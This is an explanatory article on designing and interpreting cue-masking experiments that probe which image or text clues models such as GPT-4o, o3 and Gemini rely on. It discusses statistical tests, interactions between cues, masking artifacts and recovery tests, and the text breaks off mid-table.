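Distance error also needs a guessing baseline. When photographs from the United States contained few clues, the models in Li and colleagues' study tended to guess longitudes near the middle of the country. A guess there can't be off by the country's full width, so the error stays moderate even without any evidence of the location.

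Accuracy also depends on how exact the answer has to be. On Huang and colleagues' photographs from six countries, GPT-4o named the right continent 94.4% of the time, the right country 90.7%, the right city 40.4% and the right street 0.6%. Hiding a cue can hardly lower the street figure, because it is already near zero (a floor effect). At the continent level there may be a ceiling effect, where the picture contains enough spare evidence that the model can lose a useful cue and still answer correctly.

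An effect is therefore easiest to detect at a level where the model is often, but not almost always, right. That level varies with the cue. Experimenters should report several levels, each with its own baseline, or choose one before seeing the results. Otherwise they can pick whichever level shows the largest drop.

### Comparing the answers one by one

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, didn't change, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. But its chance of getting a question right shifted by 4.3 percentage points on average, and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder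 test, the average shift was only 1.0 point, but GPT-4.1 got just 3.8% of those questions right without the added words, so this may be another floor effect.

To see such changes, the experimenter has to compare the two answers to each input. In the invented experiment, the counts might be:

| | Right when masked | Wrong when masked |
|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 270 | 330 |
| Wrong originally | 30 | 370 |

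The prediction switch rate is the share of inputs for which the model's answer changes. Suppose 60 of the 370 photographs in the last cell went from one wrong city to another. The switch rate is (330 + 30 + 60) ÷ 1,000, or 42%. It can't be calculated from the accuracies alone, because a drop from 60% to 30% is compatible with any rate between 30% and 100%.

Lee and colleagues, who used this measure for their Los Angeles cues, stress that it captures instability, not correctness. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) counts how often answers flip when the options in a multiple-choice question change places, and notes that a model that always gives the same wrong answer never flips. The flips were concentrated on questions where the model's top two options were nearly tied. A high switch rate after masking may therefore occur even if the cue was unimportant, because the top options were already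 close.

McNemar's test checks whether a drop could be luck. It uses only the inputs that the model got right in one condition and wrong in the other. If *b* answers go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the statistic, in the version that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

If the mask made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The invented experiment gives 299² ÷ 360, or about 248, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

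Small experiments are harder to judge. When Xu and colleagues covered one cue in each of their 172 photographs, o3 named about six fewer cities correctly. If six answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the statistic is 4.2. If ten went wrong and four went right, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the statistic is 1.8, which is well within the range of chance. With so few changes, it is safer to use the exact version of the test, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does. The exact test treats each change as a fair coin toss and calculates how often the tosses would split at least this unevenly, which is 3% of the time for six against none and 18% for ten against four.

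An experimenter also needs a margin of error for the drop. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference between the two runs' scores on each question, because questions that are hard in one run tend to be hard in the other. In the invented experiment, this gives a drop of 30 points with a margin of 3.2 either way. Treating the two runs as unrelated would widen the margin to 4.2.

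Corrected retention is a ratio, so a bootstrap is more convenient. The experimenter draws 1,000 photographs at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio, repeating this process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results would run from about 0.18 to 0.32 if the baseline stays fixed at 20%.

These calculations assume that the inputs are independent. Lee and colleagues collected up to four views from each spot in Los Angeles, and four views of one crossroads provide less information than views of four different ones. Miller accounts for such dependence by treating related questions as a cluster, which tripled the standard error on one reading test.

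### Repeating the runs

Some of the changes come only from the randomness in the model's answers. In the invented experiment, suppose that 40 of the 360 changes between right and wrong, 20 in each direction, were in answers about photographs without text. The mask didn't alter those photographs, so those 40 changes are noise.

A single run can therefore mislead. Without seeing the material, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* at least once in three attempts, but only four of them every time. Most of the tasks it passed in any one blind run would be lucky guesses.

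Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much repeated runs can help. The example is a coding test with 164 questions, close to the number of photographs Xu and colleagues had. If the analysis ignores which questions each model got right, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Some studies take a majority vote over the runs instead, but Wang notes that, unlike averaging, voting changes the average score.

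Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless zero is the setting of interest. At zero, a model always gives whichever answer to a yes-or-no question it would otherwise give more often. A mask that lowers its chance of being right from 60% to 40% therefore appears to lower its accuracy on that question from 100% to 0%, while one that lowers the chance from 95% to 55% appears to have no effect.

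Testing many cues also makes false alarms more likely. If an experimenter masks ten cues that have no effect and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the question-by-question analysis to several conditions at once and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

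### Refusals and unreadable answers

A model may also refuse to answer, or reply in a form that the scoring software can't read. Suppose 200 of the model's 700 failures on the masked photographs are refusals. Accuracy is 30% if they count as errors and 37.5% (300 ÷ 800) if they are left out, which raises retention from 0.50 to 0.63. If the model would have answered all 200 correctly, its accuracy would be 50%. The experimenter should therefore report refusals separately, because a mask may make the model more cautious without making it less able to infer the city.

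Researchers should count unreadable answers separately. Li and colleagues report the share of images for which a model returned a complete answer in the required format. Huang and colleagues allowed up to five attempts to get a valid answer before recording a failure. But some replies that look like failures are informative. When *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) removed the images from its questions, 9.2% of the replies from 28 models explicitly said that necessary visual evidence was missing. The study counted these separately from empty outputs, technical errors and general refusals.

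Including only inputs with usable answers in both conditions can badly distort the comparison. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared answers with and without the image on 4,751 questions, but GPT-5.5 had usable answers in both conditions for only 805 of them. Those were probably the questions whose wording helped most, so the model's accuracy without the image may look better on them than it would on the full set. Refusals can also make the guessing baseline too low. A model that refuses to name a city for a blank picture scores zero, even if it would answer London for a masked photograph that contained just as little information.

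## When several cues support the same answer

Removing a cue sometimes leaves the model's answer unchanged. Xu and colleagues, who compared several ways of editing the same cue, tested a model that placed a photograph in Columbus, Ohio. Its explanation relied mainly on the Tiffany & Co. and Gucci storefronts. When the researchers removed the Tiffany storefront, the model still answered Columbus, but its new explanation cited other evidence.

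Hiding the storefront made little difference to the answers, perhaps because the storefront and the rest of the scene were each enough to identify the place. Cues are redundant when two or more support the same answer, so hiding one changes little. A small drop in accuracy shows that the model can manage without a cue, but not that it ignored the cue when it was there.

Xu and colleagues call what happened in Columbus "compensatory cue reweighting", meaning that the model gives the other cues more weight once the main one is gone. One photograph can't establish that this reweighting occurred. The other cues may have had enough weight from the start, or the model may have mentioned the storefront in its explanation without using it to reach the answer.

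### Necessary and sufficient cues

A cue is necessary if hiding only that cue makes the model stop giving the answer. It is sufficient if the model still gives the answer when every other cue is hidden. The Tiffany storefront wasn't necessary, and nobody tested whether it was sufficient.

A hide-one design hides each cue in turn to test whether it is necessary. A keep-one design hides everything except one cue to test whether that cue is sufficient. Keep-one results are harder to trust, because a lone street sign on a grey background looks very unlike a normal photograph, and the model may fail for that reason.

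A cue can be necessary for a precise answer but not for a rough one. In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), OpenAI's o3 recognised Dushu Lake Christian Church in Suzhou, China. With the church masked, o3 no longer identified the exact location but still named Suzhou, citing the wide stretch of water and the skyline.

A cue can also be necessary for one input but not for another. Dinga and Schiewe (2025), in *What do you see?*, asked Moondream2, a small open model, to describe maps of central London and downtown Vancouver. With place labels on the maps, the model named both cities. Without them, it still named London but described Vancouver only as "a city". Dinga and Schiewe suggest the model may have seen more of London in training.

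### A street sign and a licence plate

In a hypothetical set of photographs, every photograph shows a street sign and a licence plate. A model names the right city for 60% of the photographs.

| What the experimenter hides | City accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | – |
| The sign | 58% | 2 points |
| The plate | 57% | 3 points |
| Both | 25% | 35 points |

A hide-one experiment would leave out the last row. The experimenter would see drops of 2 and 3 points and might conclude that neither cue matters much. Yet hiding both costs the model 35 points. The difference between the joint drop and the sum of the single drops measures the interaction between the cues:

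interaction = 35 − (2 + 3) = 30 points

With this definition, a positive interaction indicates redundancy, and zero means that the drop from hiding both cues equals the sum of the drops from hiding each one. If hiding a cue never turns a wrong answer into a right one, either cue was enough without the other for at least 30 of every 100 photographs.

The same thing could be happening in Los Angeles, where Lee and colleagues hid cues one at a time. Removing only the text or only the vehicles changed few answers, but the study doesn't show what removing both would have done.

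### Dividing the credit

The sign's share of the 35 points depends on whether the plate is visible. Revealing the sign adds 32 points if the plate is hidden, but only 2 if the plate is visible.

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked on the similar problem of how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. He imagined the players joining one at a time and credited each with the increase in winnings when they joined. A player's share, now called the Shapley value, is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining. In a cue-masking experiment, the cues are the players and accuracy is the winnings.

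| Order in which the cues appear | Credit to the sign | Credit to the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then plate | 57 − 25 = 32 | 60 − 57 = 3 |
| Plate, then sign | 60 − 58 = 2 | 58 − 25 = 33 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 17 | 18 |

The shares add up to the full 35 points, and neither cue looks useless any more. But the averaging conceals how the cues work together. Very different experiments can produce the same shares:

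| | Redundant cues | Separate cues | Cues that need each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sign hidden | 58% | 43% | 27% |
| Plate hidden | 57% | 42% | 26% |
| Both hidden | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Sum of single drops | 5 points | 35 points | 67 points |
| Shapley shares (sign, plate) | 17, 18 | 17, 18 | 17, 18 |

Blurring only the sign could lower the model's accuracy by 2, 17 or 33 points, and you can't work out which from the Shapley shares alone. Experimenters who report Shapley shares should therefore also report the accuracies used to calculate them.

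Dinga and Schiewe calculated how much each region of the labelled London map contributed to the word "London" in the model's description. The regions with "London" printed on them contributed most. The model also named London from the unlabelled map, where the contributions were spread more evenly, so the labels' high contribution didn't mean that the model needed them.

### Cues that work only together

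When a model can use cues only in combination, the accuracy drops from masking each cue alone add up to more than the drop from masking them all together. In the table above, the individual drops add up to 67 points, which is more than the model's entire accuracy.

The separate effects of hiding two cues can add up to more than the effect of hiding both, because the experimenter counts the same lost answers twice. Suppose the sign says "Springfield", a name that many American towns share, and the plate is from Illinois. Together they identify Springfield, Illinois. Without the plate, the model may choose Springfield, Missouri, and without the sign, it may guess Chicago. Hiding either cue then loses the correct answer, so hiding the other as well loses nothing more.

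*Global Cross-Modal Geo-Localization* (2026) may contain a real case. It tests a system that matches a written description of a scene to a satellite image of the same place. The system ranked the right image first 57.90% of the time with the full description, and 10.93% of the time with only the object names. Removing only the object names also caused a large drop. This could be because a word such as "building" fits many places until a colour or layout narrows it down, and layout words do little without an object to describe. But a bare list of nouns is also an unusual description, which may account for some of the loss.

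### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of hidden and visible cues, so *k* cues need 2^*k* conditions. Two cues need 4 conditions, six need 64 and ten need 1,024. With 1,000 photographs and three runs of each condition, six cues would take 192,000 queries.

Masking every combination of cues lets the experimenter calculate every interaction and the exact Shapley shares. Dinga and Schiewe masked all combinations of map regions for this reason, and they note that this takes a lot of computation. Dividing a map into a four-by-four grid would require 65,536 versions of one map. Researchers often estimate Shapley shares from a random sample of orders instead.

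Researchers must also be able to hide each cue in the images independently, which is easiest when software has assembled the images. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses one such collection, UrbanCars, to study two misleading cues, the background and an accompanying object. The researchers can counter the influence on a classifier of one cue alone, both cues at once, or one cue after the other.

Hiding each cue alone and then each pair takes fewer conditions. Six cues need 22, including the unmasked originals. This will reveal two cues that back each other up, but it can miss three. If a city's name appears on a bus, a shop and a street sign, hiding any two still leaves the name visible on the third.

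A design with even fewer conditions hides one cue at a time and adds a condition in which all the cues are hidden. For six cues, that makes eight conditions, including the one with nothing hidden. If hiding all the cues causes a much larger drop than the single drops combined, some cues are redundant, though the experimenter won't know which. Some cues may be redundant even without a much larger drop, because other cues that work only in combination can offset the effect of redundancy on this comparison.

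### Hiding cues one after another

In cumulative masking, the experimenter hides one cue at a time, keeping the earlier ones hidden, until all are hidden. Six cues need only seven conditions, but the results depend on the order, because nearly all of the drop is attributed to whichever of the supporting cues is hidden last. In the invented photographs, hiding the sign first produces a drop of 2 points, and then hiding the plate produces a further drop of 33. If the plate is hidden first, the drops are 3 points for the plate and 32 for the sign.

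Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, used cumulative masking to study hiring. Employers often remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models could still infer ethnicity and gender. They generated 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. One version might list Malay as a language and volunteering at a mosque.

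They then removed the four categories in a fixed order and asked Gemini 3 Flash to classify the candidates. The scores are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. This metric penalizes both missed members and wrong assignments in each group, then averages over the groups.

| Categories removed | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.972 |
| Hobbies | 0.861 | about 0.97–0.99 |
| Hobbies, volunteering | 0.774 | about 0.97–0.99 |
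| Hobbies, volunteering, activities | 0.474 | about 0.97–0.99 |
| All four | 0.472 | 0.130 |

The model still inferred ethnicity almost perfectly when languages were the only cue left, so languages were sufficient. When they were removed, its score was close to the 0.10 it would get by assigning every candidate to the same ethnic group.

Tan and colleagues conclude that language dominates the inference of ethnicity, but their order of removal can't show that. They always removed languages last, so they never tested the other three categories without languages. Volunteering at a mosque or playing in an ensemble of kompang (Malay hand drums) would probably reveal a candidate's ethnicity too. Languages and volunteering could be as redundant as the sign and the plate, in which case an employer who deleted only the languages would do very little to hide ethnicity.

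The gender scores have a similar problem. Removing activities lowered the score by 0.300, while removing hobbies lowered it by only 0.119. But hobbies were removed first, when activities and volunteering could still support the answer. After activities were removed, only languages remained, which are almost uninformative about gender in these résumés. If the order had been reversed, removing hobbies might have caused the larger drop. The results do show that several categories contributed to the inference, which is how Tan and colleagues interpret them.

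The privacy system that Wu and colleagues built also edits a photograph cumulatively, for up to 20 turns, until Gemini 2.5 Pro can no longer tell where it was taken. The last edit may succeed only because earlier ones dealt with other clues, so the result shouldn't be attributed to that edit alone. Wu and colleagues point out that clues may remain after the system stops, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro still named the right city for 13.8% of the edited photographs.

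### Hiding related cues as a group

In group masking, the experimenter hides cues together if they are likely to support the same answer. This is a compromise between hiding cues one at a time and testing every combination. When Li and colleagues masked text, for instance, they treated signage, shop names and licence plates as one category. In the invented photographs, group masking would reveal the 35-point drop immediately.

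The group result doesn't show which cue mattered, but the experimenter can split a group afterwards. With six cues in three pairs, testing every combination of pairs takes eight conditions, and separating the cues in one pair takes two more. It helps to group cues by what they reveal rather than by appearance. For example, a flag and a menu may both reveal the country, although only the menu is text.

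In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) masked cues in groups of three and measured whether the model then relied more on the remaining cues. They were studying language models as stand-ins for people in surveys. They gave GPT-5-mini descriptions of 1,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, each with 31 facts such as age, health and attitude to tradition, and asked it to answer 15 questions as each person would.

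For each question, Suchecki and Florès removed the three facts with the highest Shapley shares. For life satisfaction, these were feelings about household income, self-rated health and main activity. They had calculated the shares from a statistical model of GPT-5-mini's answers, without hiding any facts, so they needed masking to test whether the facts affected the answers.

The researchers measured how much of the variation in the model's answers they could predict from the facts in the description, on a scale where 1 is the total variation in the real people's answers. This doesn't measure accuracy, since the model's answers could be predictable and wrong. Removing the three facts lowered the figure from 0.427 to 0.230, so a good deal of the predictable variation remained with the other 28 facts.

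The more telling comparison uses only those 28 facts. When GPT-5-mini could see all 31, the 28 predicted 0.184 of the variation. With the top three removed, the same 28 predicted 0.230, or 1.25 times as much (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.38). So the model either relied more on the remaining facts or used them to infer the missing ones. But the increase replaced only 19% of the predictive power lost with the top three, and 14% when Suchecki and Florès kept the three headings and wrote "not recorded" beside them.

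In an earlier run, Suchecki and Florès removed only the top fact, and the second-ranked fact became the best predictor for 13 of the 15 questions. They call this their most direct evidence that the model works through an ordered hierarchy of cues. But the second-ranked fact would normally become the best predictor even if GPT-5-mini gave every remaining fact the same weight as before. The comparison of the 28 facts is better evidence of compensation because it shows that their combined influence grew.

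## When the mask itself changes the answer

Painting a grey rectangle over the words on the gable in Riga removes the words but also adds a new shape to the image, and that shape may change the model's answer. A masking artifact is a change in the answer caused by the look or form of the mask rather than the loss of the cue.

A mask can make the hidden cue seem more or less important than it is. A masked photograph may look unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model makes mistakes that have nothing to do with the missing cue, and the experiment overestimates the cue's importance. The mask's shape may also reveal what it covers. If a model can recognize a covered stop sign from an octagonal patch at a crossroads, it stays more accurate than it would if the cue were fully hidden, and the experiment underestimates the cue's importance.

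### From flatworms to crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the first problem in two types of image classifier. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and can't process a picture with a hole in it, so the researchers filled the gaps with black. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a set, so the researchers could leave squares out instead of filling them.

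"Missingness Bias in Model Debugging" reports tests on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with squares removed. When parts of a picture of a flatworm were blacked out, ResNet-50 answered crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. ViT-S, with the same squares left out of its input instead of blacked out, answered flatworm or sea slug. Across all 10,000 photographs, with half of each picture removed at random, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S spread its answers about evenly over the classes.

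The black squares look somewhat like a crossword, which could explain the errors, but so could the loss of evidence. To check, Jain and colleagues blacked out the least relevant squares first, which were mostly background. ResNet-50 still changed its answers quickly. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

One of their smaller experiments is very close to cue masking. They hid the people in 21,634 photographs behind black patches and checked whether the models still listed the same other objects. ResNet-50's lists changed more than ViT-S's. An experimenter who had tested only ResNet-50 might have concluded that it relied heavily on people to recognise things like tennis rackets. Some of that reliance may be real, but the black patches themselves could also change the lists.

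ResNet-50 behaved much the same when the patches were filled with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random noise. Blurring reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out the contents of a fully blurred picture.

Most experimenters who use commercial models can only send whole pictures, so they can't leave squares out. Blacking squares out affected ViT-S much less than ResNet-50, though leaving them out worked even better for ViT-S. Both were small, older classifiers with fewer than 30 million parameters and a fixed list of labels. A current model asked to name a city won't answer "crossword puzzle", but an odd-looking picture might still push it towards a default such as London, or towards refusing.

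### Correcting the bias afterwards

Masking can also change a transformer's answer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (March 2026), Sridhar, Xue and Wong gave a vision transformer a brain scan, which it correctly classified as "tumour". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible, the model classified it as "healthy". Across the whole set of scans, masking shifted the model's predictions towards "healthy", even when the masks avoided the central area where tumours were most likely to be.

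They measure this drift by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after masking. If *p* is an answer's share on the original inputs and *q* its share on the masked inputs, then, adding up over all the answers:

bias = Σ q × ln(q ÷ p)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the shares don't change. Suppose a model answers "tumour" for half the original scans and "healthy" for the other half, but "healthy" for 80% of the masked ones. The bias is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. Errors that cancel out don't affect the measure, because it is calculated only from the totals.

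Earlier remedies retrained the model or changed its design. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model alone and correct its output. A classifier gives every possible answer a score and chooses the highest. Their method, MCal, adjusts the scores with a linear formula:

corrected scores = W × scores + b

For the four diagnoses in the brain scans, *W* contains 16 numbers and *b* contains four. A short optimisation sets these 20 numbers so that the corrected answer on a masked input matches the model's answer on the original. The bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so each amount has a separate correction.

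MCal consistently reduced the bias across eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables of patient data, often more than retraining did, without making the classifiers less accurate. Much of its advantage seems to come from using a separate correction for each amount of masking, because a single correction for all amounts usually did worse than retraining. On two of the three datasets made up of tables, the bias increased when XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, used its built-in support for missing values, so a model designed to accept gaps does not necessarily handle them well.

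MCal takes only seconds to fit, but it needs the model's score for each answer. Many commercial models don't provide these scores, and an open question like "Which city is this?" has no fixed list of answers to score. MCal also learns to restore the original answer, so if experimenters fitted it on photographs with the text covered, it would learn to undo the loss they wanted to measure. Fitting it on photographs with patches elsewhere would avoid this.

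### What the outline gives away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed how much information a mask can carry. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and methods that mark the pixels most important to a classifier's answer. Then they trained a new network only on maps of which pixels were marked, without the pictures' colours. It classified almost 80% of the pictures correctly, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

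Those maps are an extreme case, because the methods generate a new one for every picture from the classifier itself. A box around a shop sign reveals far less, but a mask cut to the outline of a palm tree might reveal as much as the tree did.

Rong and colleagues separate the mask's contribution from that of the visible pixels. Let *C* be the correct answer, *M* the mask and *x′* the masked picture. *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, and a vertical bar means "given":

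I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is everything the masked picture reveals about the answer. The first term on the right is what the visible pixels add if you already know the mask, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask adds if you already have the masked picture, and it is zero when the mask is plainly visible in that picture.

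Suppose a model has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a plain background. Both are equally likely, so the answer is worth one bit of information. If a black patch covers the object, the remaining pixels give 0 bits about the answer, but the patch's position gives the full 1 bit. The patch is plainly visible, so nothing is subtracted. The sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a model could be right every time with the object hidden. If the fill blends in perfectly, the picture no longer shows where the mask was, so that bit is subtracted and the sum is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

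A fill that nobody can detect would therefore stop the leak. Rong and colleagues replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise. A network trained to detect filled pixels was almost always right when the fill was a fixed colour, but much less accurate with the new fill.

Leaving squares out of a transformer's input doesn't solve this problem, because the remaining squares keep their position labels, and the model could in principle work out the outline from the gaps. Another option is to cover the cue with a rectangle, whatever the cue's shape. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a rectangle over a pair of sunglasses may also cover the nose and ears, and that the model may associate the rectangle itself with something like a crate.

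### Training a new model on masked inputs

If a model does badly on masked inputs because it has never seen any, one solution is to train a model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network from scratch on pictures masked the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The masked pictures still contained enough information to classify most of them, but the original network couldn't use it.

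Hooker and colleagues call their procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Retraining changes what the accuracy measures. The 0.5% measures how well the original model performs on damaged pictures, while the 63.53% reflects how much information remains for a model that has learned to use it. Neither figure shows which pixels the original model used on undamaged pictures.

Hooker and colleagues compared removal with and without retraining on artificial data. Each data point had 16 numbers, of which only four carried information about the answer. Without retraining, a simple linear model quickly got worse as they removed the other 12. With retraining, its performance didn't drop until they started removing the four. They take this as a success for retraining, since the 12 numbers were uninformative. But by their formula, all 16 numbers shared a source of noise, so the original model would have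 used the 12 to cancel the noise in the four. The original model did depend on the 12, and the retrained model learned to work without them.

The more useful result depends on the experiment's purpose. The retrained model's result helps in judging whether a masked post is safe to publish, because a determined attacker could train such a model. It doesn't help in finding out what Gemini relies on, and the experimenter couldn't retrain Gemini anyway. Retraining can also increase how much information leaks through the mask, because the new model can learn what each outline means from thousands of examples.

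Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Evaluating a single explanation method took Rong and colleagues about 3,900 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with their own fill and no retraining. Their fill ranked the explanation methods in nearly the same order with or without retraining, so they recommend skipping it. However, neither procedure is a perfect standard, because *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found what it calls a "blurriness bias" in the scores from both.

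### Control masks and different fills

Experimenters who can only send inputs to a commercial model must handle artifacts by changing those inputs. The most useful remedy takes one extra run with a matched control mask, like the patches painted outside the text in the invented experiment.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, used both control masks and several fills to study how models read text in pictures. They made a copy of each picture with the text covered by a fill. By comparing the model's internal activity on the original and the copy, they extracted directions in that activity that seemed to represent text. They then removed those directions while the model answered questions about the original pictures. If the directions do represent text, removing them should stop the model from reading it.

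| How they made the copies | Fall in text-reading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text filled in by LaMa, an inpainting network | 69.6 points |
| Text filled in by SDXL, an image generator | 67.8 points |
| Text blurred | 64.2 points |
| Random boxes without text filled in | 0.1 points |

The 0.1-point change for random boxes means that the directions learned from them had almost nothing to do with reading, so inpainting alone can't explain the large falls in the other rows. It doesn't mean that covering random parts of a picture hardly affects reading. The three fills also agree, so a quirk of one fill is unlikely to have produced the result.

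The random boxes could still be a poor match for the text boxes. Steinberg and Gal matched them in number, area and proportions, but not in what they covered. Text has sharp edges and strong contrast, and usually sits on something like a sign or a screen. A random box may land on a bare wall, where the fill is more wall and the picture barely changes. A stricter test would fill over detailed objects that have no writing on them, such as patterned tiles.

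The same weakness can distort an ordinary accuracy drop. In the invented experiment, the control patches lowered accuracy by 8 points, which left a net drop of 22 points for the text. Suppose half of the control patches fell on sky or empty road and had no effect. The other half, on detailed surfaces, must then have lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points. If all the control patches had been on detailed surfaces, the net drop would have been only 14 points. That figure could be too low, since a patch on a detailed surface may hide another useful cue, such as an unusual balcony. Reporting results for both kinds of control would give a range for the net drop.

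It helps to try several fills because they have different faults. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes, for example, that filling with the average colour hardly changes pixels that were already close to it. Flat colours also add sharp edges. If a cue seems important under several fills, the result probably isn't due to a single fault. But every fill goes in the same place, so the mask's position could still leak information even when the fills agree. Inpainting hides the edges best, but someone has to check what it adds, as Steinberg and Gal did by inspecting 50 of their pictures by eye.

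Another remedy is to average over many plausible replacements. Instead of one blank sign, the experimenter makes, say, 20 versions of the photograph with different signs and averages the model's answers:

average chance of an answer = Σ (chance of each replacement × chance of the answer with that replacement)

Averaging the model's answers over 20 replacements avoids strange-looking inputs, but it needs 20 times as many queries, and the result depends on where the replacements come from. Suppose the model answers Riga 90% of the time when the image contains a Latvian sign and 10% of the time otherwise. An image generator that fills the gap based on the rest of the street might produce Latvian signs in three cases out of four. The average is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, because the generator has put much of the hidden cue back. If only one replacement sign in ten is Latvian, the average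 is 18%, but most of the signs are then false evidence about the location.

### Redacted text

Masks in text cause the same two problems. Deleting names breaks the grammar, so a model may do worse because the sentences are hard to follow. Placeholders preserve the grammar but may be unfamiliar. In their exam questions, Sridhar and colleagues replaced words with the made-up word "UNKWORDS" and also tried deleting them, which shortened the text. Changing the replacement had inconsistent effects on the bias across their datasets, so there is no obviously neutral way to remove a word.

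A control for text would hide the same number of words, similar in kind and position to the masked cues, but chosen because they reveal nothing about the attribute. If the cues are place names, the control might hide the names of films or pets. Choosing these words takes judgement, because the name of a film can also hint at the writer's age or country.

A redaction mark also shows that there was something to hide. If an anonymiser removes only medical and religious terms, each mark reveals that the writer mentioned one. Even if the marks are neutral, their number can reveal the answer. Suppose half the posts in a dataset are by Londoners, and 60% of those posts contain a place name, compared with 20% of the others. After masking the place names, a model could answer "London" whenever it sees a mark and "elsewhere" when it doesn't. It would be right for 60% of the Londoners' posts and 80%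 of the others, or 70% overall, without using any of the remaining text. Guessing would score 50%, and the experimenter might mistakenly attribute the difference to dialect.

Adding the same marks to posts that contained no place names would hide this pattern, but it would also damage more of the text. Replacing names with ordinary phrases such as "my town" leaves no visible mark, though the phrases may still be more common in one group's posts. A mark such as "REDACTED" might also make a chat model more likely to refuse to answer.

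### Checks for a masking study

1. Look for a control mask, and look at where it falls. It should cover areas as detailed as the ones that contained the cue.
2. See whether the result holds for at least two fills with different faults, such as a flat patch and inpainting.
3. Ask how well a model does with the mask alone. If the outlines, or the number and position of the placeholders, allow it to beat the guessing baseline, the mask is leaking information.
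4. Read the wrong answers. If they pile up on one or two options under the control mask as well, the mask is probably pushing the model towards them.
5. Check whether the researchers tested the original model or trained a new one. A retrained model shows what information is left in the data.
6. Look at some masked inputs yourself. Smears, legible letters and sentences that no longer make sense are often easy to spot.

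## When the model reconstructs the hidden cue

A mask can also fail because the model reconstructs the hidden cue from the remaining text and then uses it. Suppose someone posts, "I've had a season ticket at XXXX for years, and I still can't believe we won the league at 5,000 to 1." The experimenter has hidden the name of a football club and asks the model where the writer lives. Leicester City won the English league at those odds in 2016. A model that has learned this can fill in the club and then infer from it that the writer lives in Leicester.

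Suppose the post had instead said, "I've had a season ticket at XXXX for years, and I always walk home along Narborough Road." Narborough Road is in Leicester, so the road and the club are redundant cues, and the model can name the city without inferring the club.

Accuracy stays high in both cases, but the conclusions differ. If the post mentions Narborough Road, the model can make the inference without the club's name. When only the odds remain, the model needs the name and reconstructs it from the odds, so the experiment does not test what the model does without that cue.

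Hiding cues in combination doesn't show whether the model reconstructs a hidden cue from another one or each cue supports the answer directly. Hiding only the club weakens the inference only a little because the model can infer the club from the odds, and hiding only the odds weakens it only a little because the club is still visible. Hiding both weakens it a lot. The street sign and the licence plate produced the same pattern, even though each of them supported the answer directly.

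### The recovery test

In a recovery test, the experimenter asks the model to name the hidden cue, such as which club the writer supports or what the covered sign said. They show the model the masked input in a new conversation so that an earlier answer about the city can't influence it. They then compare accuracy on the original question between the inputs where the model recovered the cue and those where it didn't.

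In an invented example with 200 masked photographs, the results might be:

| | Photographs | City accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sign recovered | 80 | 75% | 60 |
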